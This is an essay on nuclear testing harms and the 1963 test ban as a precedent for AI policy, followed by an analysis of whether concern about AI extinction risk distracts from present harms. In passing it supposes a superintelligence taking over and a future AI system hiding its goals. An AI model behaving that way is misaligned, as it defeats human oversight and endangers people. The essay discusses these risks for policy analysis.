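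The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, which it then governed for the United Nations. One projection estimates that the fallout will cause about 170 extra cancers over the islanders' lifetimes. The US government recognises only three atolls for cancer screening, but Makhijani (2025), in *Legacy of US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands*, uses the government's own measurements to show that fallout reached the whole country. On Majuro, officially a "very low exposure" atoll, gamma radiation briefly reached up to 300 times the natural level. Most cancers on the more distant atolls probably have other causes, but nobody can tell which cancers those are, and screening would help those patients too. A 1986 settlement set aside $150 million for claims. The tribunal that heard them awarded more than $2 billion, most of which the islanders have never received.

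The U.S. government exploded 100 bombs at or above ground level in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. Wind carried the fallout over ranches and small towns, whose residents became known as downwinders, and then across the country. Burr and Montford cite a tentative government estimate from 2001 that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths from cancer in the United States.

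The weapons programme also harmed uranium miners, who breathed in radon, a radioactive gas. From 1950, government doctors studied the miners' health without warning them of the danger. Many of the miners were Navajo. According to Native News Online, nearly 30 million tons of uranium came out of Navajo land between 1944 and 1986.

Since 1990 the government has compensated some of these people. A downwinder has to show that they lived in a listed area for long enough and later developed a listed cancer. They do not have to show that fallout caused it. By August 2026 the programme had paid over $3.3 billion to just under 52,000 claimants, or about $63,000 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). It does not cover Marshall Islanders. People who lived near the first atomic test, in New Mexico in 1945, did not qualify until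 Congress revived and widened the programme in 2025. The 2025 law also extended the cutoff for uranium workers' employment from 1971 to 1990, as Silversmith reports.

Much of the harm from nuclear testing fell on people who had little say in the decision to test. Writers who compare AI with colonialism would recognise this pattern.

### Counting harm that nobody can trace

Compensation without proof of cause makes sense because of how small doses work. Regulators usually assume that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion. The expected number of deaths is then

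people exposed × average dose × extra risk of death per unit of dose

About 165 million people lived in the United States in the mid-1950s, so 11,000 deaths from fallout amount to one for every 15,000 people. If about one in five of them would have died of cancer anyway, that is 33 million deaths, and fallout adds only one for every 3,000. Doctors could not tell which deaths fallout had caused, and the increase might not be noticeable in any one town.

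*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that some AI harms have this form. The essay mainly compares AI with PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that DuPont knew were harmful decades before the public did, but it also draws on the regulation of radiation. One of its examples is a program that consistently ranks certain job applicants a little lower. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program lowers the chance of a job offer by one percentage point for each of a million applicants. Together they lose 10,000 offers, but none can show that they would otherwise have got the job.

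This comparison makes a better case for taking slow harm seriously than the nuclear winter one, because it explains how a large total harm can stay hidden. It also shows who has to find that harm. DuPont suppressed its own findings, and the US Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that atmospheric tests damaged health while its internal studies raised questions about contaminated food. AI companies likewise hold much of the evidence about their products' effects.

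The estimate of 11,000 deaths depends heavily on the assumption that even small doses are harmful. If doses below some threshold are harmless, most of those deaths disappear from the estimate. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the assumption, and the essay objects that he did so without new evidence. The uncertainty is greater for AI. The essay acknowledges that the physics of radiation doesn't change, while a small adjustment can make a model much safer or more dangerous. A hiring program may also be less biased than the manager it replaces. Fallout had no such benefit to offset the harm, so its effects were easier to add up.

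### Baby teeth

Children's teeth provided the evidence that did most to make fallout visible. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium in the body. It fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and settled in children's growing bones and teeth. In late 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking parents to send in their children's lost teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. Eric Reiss, a physician on the project, presented results to the US Senate in support of a test ban.

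Accounts of the survey sometimes exaggerate its influence. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey and local activism probably contributed to President Eisenhower's decision to suspend testing, which it dates to 1959. But Eisenhower announced the suspension in August 1958, before the survey began. The fifty-fold increase can't have persuaded anyone in 1963 either, since children don't start losing their teeth until about six. The survey also measured exposure rather than illness. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* page, Harvard researchers are still following the donors to find out how early exposure affected their health.

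The survey was part of a much larger campaign. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) ran an advertisement in which the pediatrician Benjamin Spock looked down anxiously at a small girl. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that by late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the suspension of testing to continue.

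### Why governments signed

The suspension ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Historians disagree about how much the fallout campaign contributed to the treaty.

The Nuclear Museum quotes a textbook that calls the treaty "a direct response" to public and scientific concern about environmental damage. President Kennedy appealed to that concern when he announced the agreement, speaking of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" (quoted in PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*). The treaty's text mentions radioactive contamination as a reason for the ban.

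Hamblin (2013) thinks in *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty* that evidence about health had very little effect on governments. All three powers rushed to test before the 1958 suspension, and the Soviet Union alone exploded 138 bombs in 1961 and 1962. Governments that cared mainly about contamination would hardly have done this. But Hamblin thinks they did respond to the political trouble that fallout caused. As early as 1954, Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

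Burr and Montford emphasise concern about the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China not to test a bomb. The Soviet government worried about West Germany. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both sides keener to agree. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, public opinion would probably not have been enough to produce a treaty without that shock and Nikita Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race.

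The timing supports the sceptics. In 1959, 1961 and 1962 the United States proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. People feared fallout throughout, so their fear can't explain why he changed his mind. It probably helps explain why the Americans kept making the offer, and why a ban on the dirtiest tests was the fallback when the talks on a complete ban failed.

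Those talks failed over inspections. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the Americans were asking for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The treaty avoided the problem by leaving the tests that required inspection out of the ban.

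Atmospheric tests were easier to ban partly because the debris that people objected to also drifted across borders, where other countries could detect it. With AI, the harm people notice may not come from the activity inspectors can check. Anyone can see a deepfake, but its maker may be hard to trace. A large training run may not hurt anybody at the time, though satellites can see the data centre where it takes place. Daley applies this history to a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs, and warns that every additional check would also reveal valuable secrets.

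### What the treaty left in place

| | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Strontium-90 in baby teeth** | Rising steeply through the 1950s and early 1960s | Down by half within four years |
| **American tests in Nevada** | 100 in the open air, others underground | All underground, bringing the underground total to 828 by 1992 |
| **Americans who named war as the most urgent national problem** | 64% in 1959 | 16% in 1965 |
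| **Soviet nuclear warheads** | About 4,000 in 1963 | About 40,000 in 1986 |

The treaty was a success for public health. Strontium-90 has a half-life of 29 years, so decay alone would have reduced the amount in teeth by only about 9% in four years. The rest of the decline occurred because children took in much less of it, even though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere.

The arms race continued with underground tests, partly because the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could have sunk the treaty in the Senate, made continued testing a condition of their support. The movement that had demanded a ban fell apart. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to earlier conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Boyer finds the decline striking because both superpowers were still developing and deploying new weapons. The treaty contributed to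 the decline because, with the fallout gone, ordinary families had lost their most personal reason to object to the bomb. Relations with the Soviet Union had also improved after the Cuban crisis, and the Vietnam War soon gave protesters a more immediate concern.

Nobody writing about AI seems to have used the fallout campaign as a detailed precedent. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on the same period to warn that officials used nuclear secrecy to silence critics. Waging Nonviolence (2025) compares AI with climate change and observes that protests against particular AI harms have not yet joined into a movement about larger risks. It gives the example of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, and credits the outcry with bans in cities such as San Francisco. But San Francisco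 passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest.

The campaign against fallout shows that a present harm can win support for a limit that also affects a future danger. Parents who worried about milk and physicists who worried about war could oppose the same tests, because each explosion spread fallout and helped engineers improve their weapons. The ban also made it impractical to test the largest bombs, which were too powerful to explode underground. Campaigners on AI will find a shared target only where one activity causes both problems. Restricting facial recognition protects people like Williams but does not slow the training of more capable systems. New data centres may be a more promising target, since neighbours object to their demands on water and electricity while other people fear what companies will train in them.

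Even a shared target can leave a loophole. The nearest AI equivalent of moving tests underground would be a law that covered only models that companies release. Such a law could protect the public from harmful products while developers built much more capable systems for their own use, and fewer voters would have a personal reason to complain.

Defenders of the 1963 treaty can fairly answer that the alternative was no ban, and that the treaty made later agreements easier to reach. But it also removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not agree on a treaty for one until 1996, and that treaty has never taken effect.

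## Does attention to future risk take attention away from present harm?

The parents and physicists who opposed nuclear tests could fight a present harm and a future danger together. Many critics of the AI safety movement think that present and future harms from AI compete for attention, so that talk of extinction leaves less time and money for addressing biased software, surveillance and underpaid data work. This *distraction claim* spread in the summer of 2023, after the open letter about pausing AI training and the one-sentence statement on extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Timnit Gebru and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made similar complaints. So did Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, although critics who make the claim also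 say that stories about extinction benefit technology companies.

### The claim in its strongest form

Most people who make the claim simply assert it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain how the distraction would happen. Their argument has three parts:

1. Attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can't study every danger, and funders have to choose.
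2. Future risk takes a share. People take cues from one another about what to attend to, so interest gathers on a few subjects, and extinction is dramatic enough to become one of them.
3. Present harm loses by it. Lawmakers and researchers who design their work around superintelligence have less time for privacy, biased decisions or the effects of AI on workers.

They are willing to let research on existential risk continue but don't want it to become a global priority. They also think work on extinction distracts from work on known harms, but not the other way around.

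In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp give a reason why present harm might always be ranked below future risk. They work at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, and they criticise *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. A longtermist who multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live gets an expected loss that outweighs any present injustice. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that work on present harm and work on future risk could help each other in theory, but will keep conflicting as long as people set priorities this way.

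The argument that extinction risk outweighs present harm doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, which exceeds most present harms. But a funder deciding where the next dollar should go has to consider how much it would achieve as well as the size of the problem. Someone who takes extinction very seriously might still find a better use for that dollar in protecting data workers, if research on controlling AI already had all the money it could use well.

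Attention is limited, but more attention to future risk doesn't necessarily mean less for present harm. In a hypothetical example, newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 10 of them about future risk. If future risk's share rises to 40% and the total stays at 100, articles about present harm fall from 90 to 60. If the total grows to 150, there are still 90, and if it doubles, there are 120. So the claim depends on whether worry about the future makes people more interested in AI's dangers generally.

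It is also doubtful that attention shifts only from present harm to future risk. An emergency that is already killing people can easily draw attention away from a danger that hasn't arrived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) mentions warnings that governments focused so narrowly on COVID-19 that they neglected climate change and nuclear proliferation.

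### Four supposed effects

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned the complaints in the press into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and its second is that anything with these effects distracts people from the real harms of today's AI.

| Supposed effect of the talk | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
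|---|---|
| **More hype and investment** | ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry, and some of the money could go to present problems |
| **Technology executives dominate policy debates** | They owe their prominence to money and power, and executives in other industries have usually played risks down |
| **Companies steer discussion towards the future** | Companies also react to present scandals, as when Google withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures |
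| **Politicians write laws about future AI** | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum, but they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its effort on cleaning the training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless.

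Their best point is that investors had just seen ChatGPT and hardly needed a warning about extinction to invest in generative AI. Investment grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. The California example is weaker, because a governor's veto of a bill on catastrophic risk doesn't show what happens to present harms when such a bill passes. A better test came a year later, in September 2025, when the same governor signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed another to protect users of companion chatbots, including children.

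One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter about a pause. The paper mostly defends one side, though this affiliation doesn't make its replies wrong. It also concentrates on the role of companies and politicians, and gives less attention to Richards and colleagues' argument that people copy one another's concerns.

### Ten thousand readers

The distraction claim is partly about psychology, and researchers can test that part. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or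 the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later studies also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table gives the average change among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group. Bold figures remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

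| Rating | Scale | First measurement | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | **+0.28** | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | **+0.18** | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, while concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur. Based on the reported statistics, the true effect in the third study was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction is still possible, but a large one is hard to reconcile with the results from the larger sample.

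Readers considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and rated the impact of both about equally, although the existential category included catastrophe for humanity. Müller and Spielkamp fear that the scale of a possible disaster will override all other considerations. The ratings also show no sign of this, either because readers don't reason that way or because a ten-point scale is too crude to reveal it.

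The experiments do not justify the conclusion in the blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The participants read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers may see such stories for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, because they did not have to choose between them. A minister who can introduce only one bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to turn something down. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction of individuals, but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation.

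Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who care most about future risk have a practical reason to talk about present harm.

Experts don't agree that extinction is the main worry either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk worried them most for the years up to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choice received only about twice an even share. The five-year limit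 may have discouraged experts from choosing more distant dangers.

### Laws, searches and grants

Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the warnings about future risk. Late that year, an AI governance analyst who leans towards the safety side collected five kinds of this evidence.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit better fits the claim that future risk distracts from present harm, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were already dealing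 with bias and misinformation.

The analyst used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected other searches. A rise of one standard deviation in that interest was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

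Prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of warnings than before it.

The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a grant worth about $114,000 a year in 2021 and another worth about $443,000 a year in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

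In environmentalism, few people complain that attention to climate change distracts from local pollution, even though air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. The air in rich countries became cleaner while their interest in the climate grew.

The analyst acknowledged that this evidence was weak. The statistical model assumed that no hidden cause moved several kinds of search at once, which is certainly false. Grants take months to arrange, so the foundations might not have reacted yet. Air quality could have improved even if concern about climate was a distraction, and almost all environmentalists care about long-term climate harm, so hardly anyone has a motive to complain. ChatGPT also complicates every before-and-after comparison because it made everything about AI more prominent. Attention to present harms could have risen a good deal and still been lower than it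 would have been without the warnings.

Later events have strengthened the evidence on funding. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to make AI serve people and communities. But Müller and Spielkamp say longtermists receive an outsized share of resources, and cite $336 million for AI safety research from a single funder, Open Philanthropy. Money for addressing present harms has grown, though it may still be too little.

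In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI because he considered it a burden on innovation. The revocation ended both the order's protections against bias and its reporting rules for powerful models. Both ended because of opposition to regulation, not because one had displaced the other.

The next month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is the clearest case of a public body giving up work on a present harm to concentrate on graver risks. The government was choosing crime and national security over discrimination, but it would be misleading to call that a choice of the future over the present, because the institute's new remit also included present harms such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child abuse.

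### Police, pandemics and hurricanes

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in The Washington Post that people should fear today's AI and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander answered with a series of comparisons.

Some analogies are used to question whether worries compete at all. In Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander points out that nobody says we should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality. Concern about one form of abuse tends to increase concern about the other, so economists would call them complements. People also don't say that pandemic preparedness distracts from pneumonia, or that fear of nuclear war distracts from the civil war in Ethiopia. Alexander suspects that people treat AI differently because future risk sounds like science fiction,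 so critics assume we would lose nothing by giving up concern about it.

People do sometimes argue that one cause takes resources from another. In 2007 the health specialist Roger England complained in the British Medical Journal that HIV was taking too much of the world's health aid compared with other diseases. Alexander accepts that causes compete when they draw on the same budget. His example is disability charities, which must choose between research on cures and support for disabled people. But he denies that this applies to AI, because if the Long-Term Future Fund stopped paying for research on superintelligence, it would probably spend the money on pandemics or nuclear war, not on biased algorithms.

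This was a good answer in 2021, when private donors who cared specifically about existential risk paid for much of the work. It is less convincing for governments, which now fund research on controlling advanced AI and could spend the same money on enforcing discrimination law. It also doesn't apply to talented young researchers, who might go into either field and whose choice will depend partly on which has generous funding.

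Alexander's best-known comparison is to climate change. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, he imagines someone who hears that it could cause mass famine by 2100, replies that it is already causing hurricanes and wildfires, and concludes that nobody needs to worry about famine. Alexander complains that Acemoglu's article does the same thing with AI, listing present harms and then dismissing future ones without giving a reason.

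Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* reproduces a reader's objection that hurricanes and famine are the same process at different stages, whereas narrow AI may never lead to superintelligence. Alexander replied that nobody expects a formula for granting parole to become superintelligent. He said the worry is about general learning systems such as AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and then became the world's best player of chess and shogi.

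Both of them have a point, because the comparison can support two conclusions. The first is that a present harm is not evidence against a future one. This is true whether or not the harms share a cause, and it is enough to refute Acemoglu's argument as Alexander describes it. The second is that people don't have to choose between addressing present and future harms, which does require a common cause. Burning less coal reduces the risk of both hurricanes and famine, while fixing a biased hiring program helps applicants but does nothing to keep a future AI system under control.

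The causes of present harm and future risk overlap more than they did in 2021. General-purpose models now do many jobs that once needed separate programs, so the same model may help a fraudster write messages and may also break into a company's network in a test. Safeguards on that model could reduce both dangers. But a simple scoring formula can still discriminate, and research on superintelligence will not correct it.

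Another reader imagined an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who notices that gunpowder is improving and sets up a committee to prevent explosions that could destroy whole cities. He is right about the distant future, but he can do nothing useful about nuclear weapons, and the Ottomans are about to acquire cannons that can break the city's walls. Alexander answered that the analogy depends on which danger corresponds to the cannons. If present harms are more like fireworks and superintelligence is like the cannons, the people worrying about superintelligence are right. The story therefore can't settle which concern distracts from the other.

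### Present harm as a route to catastrophe

Some researchers reject the choice between addressing present harm and future risk because they think present harms make a later catastrophe more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the idea of an *existential risk factor*, something that makes an existential catastrophe more probable or harder to deal with, though it may not directly threaten humanity's survival. A war between great powers is the usual example, and they argue that AI already in use in 2022 could be another. Recommendation algorithms spread false claims about vaccines, which would make a deadlier pandemic harder to control. Polarised politicians find it harder to pass laws about any serious danger. Competition between states over AI could raise the risk of nuclear war and tempt developers to neglect safety.

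Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how present harms could add up to a catastrophe. Most writers on existential risk imagine a *decisive* event, such as a superintelligence taking over. She adds an *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and people no longer trust what they see or hear. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. Governments struggling with crises and broken infrastructure at home can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Manipulation or job losses alone would not have ended civilisation, but together they left it unable to cope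 with the blackout.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She argues that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. But interconnection also helps countries respond to a crisis. The world recovered from the pandemic partly because scientists in several countries could share data and develop vaccines within a year. Her scenario describes a possible path to irreversible collapse, but it doesn't establish how likely it is.

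Kasirzadeh compares the gradual build-up of AI risk with greenhouse gases and with nuclear arsenals. The climate is the closer match, because scientists can estimate how much each addition matters. Every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C. The danger of nuclear war didn't rise so steadily with the number of warheads. The Cuban missile crisis happened when the Soviet Union had about a tenth of the warheads it would have in 1986. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, though Kasirzadeh wants researchers to build simulations and look for early warning signs.

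If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to work on some present harms, but not all of them. She notes that not every social risk has existential implications, and it is hard to see how a biased hiring program would help bring down a power grid. Such a person would give higher priority to insecure devices and collapsing trust, but work on many of the injustices that AI ethicists care about most would still have to be justified by the wrong done to particular people.

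### A shared policy and a real conflict

Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced systems, combined with many separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. Richards and colleagues expect everyone to agree that autonomous AI should not be part of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Alexander recommends research on how AI systems reach their decisions, which could expose an unfair parole program today and, later, a system that hides its goals.

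Legal protection for whistleblowers would serve both sides more directly, because companies often know about problems first. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research suggesting that Instagram harmed some teenage girls. In 2024, as Swoboda and colleagues mention, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements stopped staff from reporting safety risks. A single law could protect both kinds of whistleblower. California's 2025 law protects certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers, and legislators could, without weakening it, extend it to those who report discrimination or harm to children.

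No such solution exists for the open release of powerful models. People who fear misuse or loss of control want to stop companies from publishing the weights of the most capable systems, since nobody can recall them afterwards. Richards and colleagues accept that this makes sense as a way to reduce those risks, but warn that it could make AI less transparent and help a few companies become monopolies. Researchers can check a model for bias much more thoroughly if they have the weights, and a small company that can download a good model doesn't depend on OpenAI or Google.

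A government could reduce the conflict by exempting weaker models and giving approved researchers private access to the rest. That would address much of the concern about transparency but do little about monopoly, because small companies would still have to rent the best models from the firms that built them. Legislators who consider concentrated corporate power the most serious present harm want the opposite laws from those who consider a model that cannot be recalled the most serious future danger.
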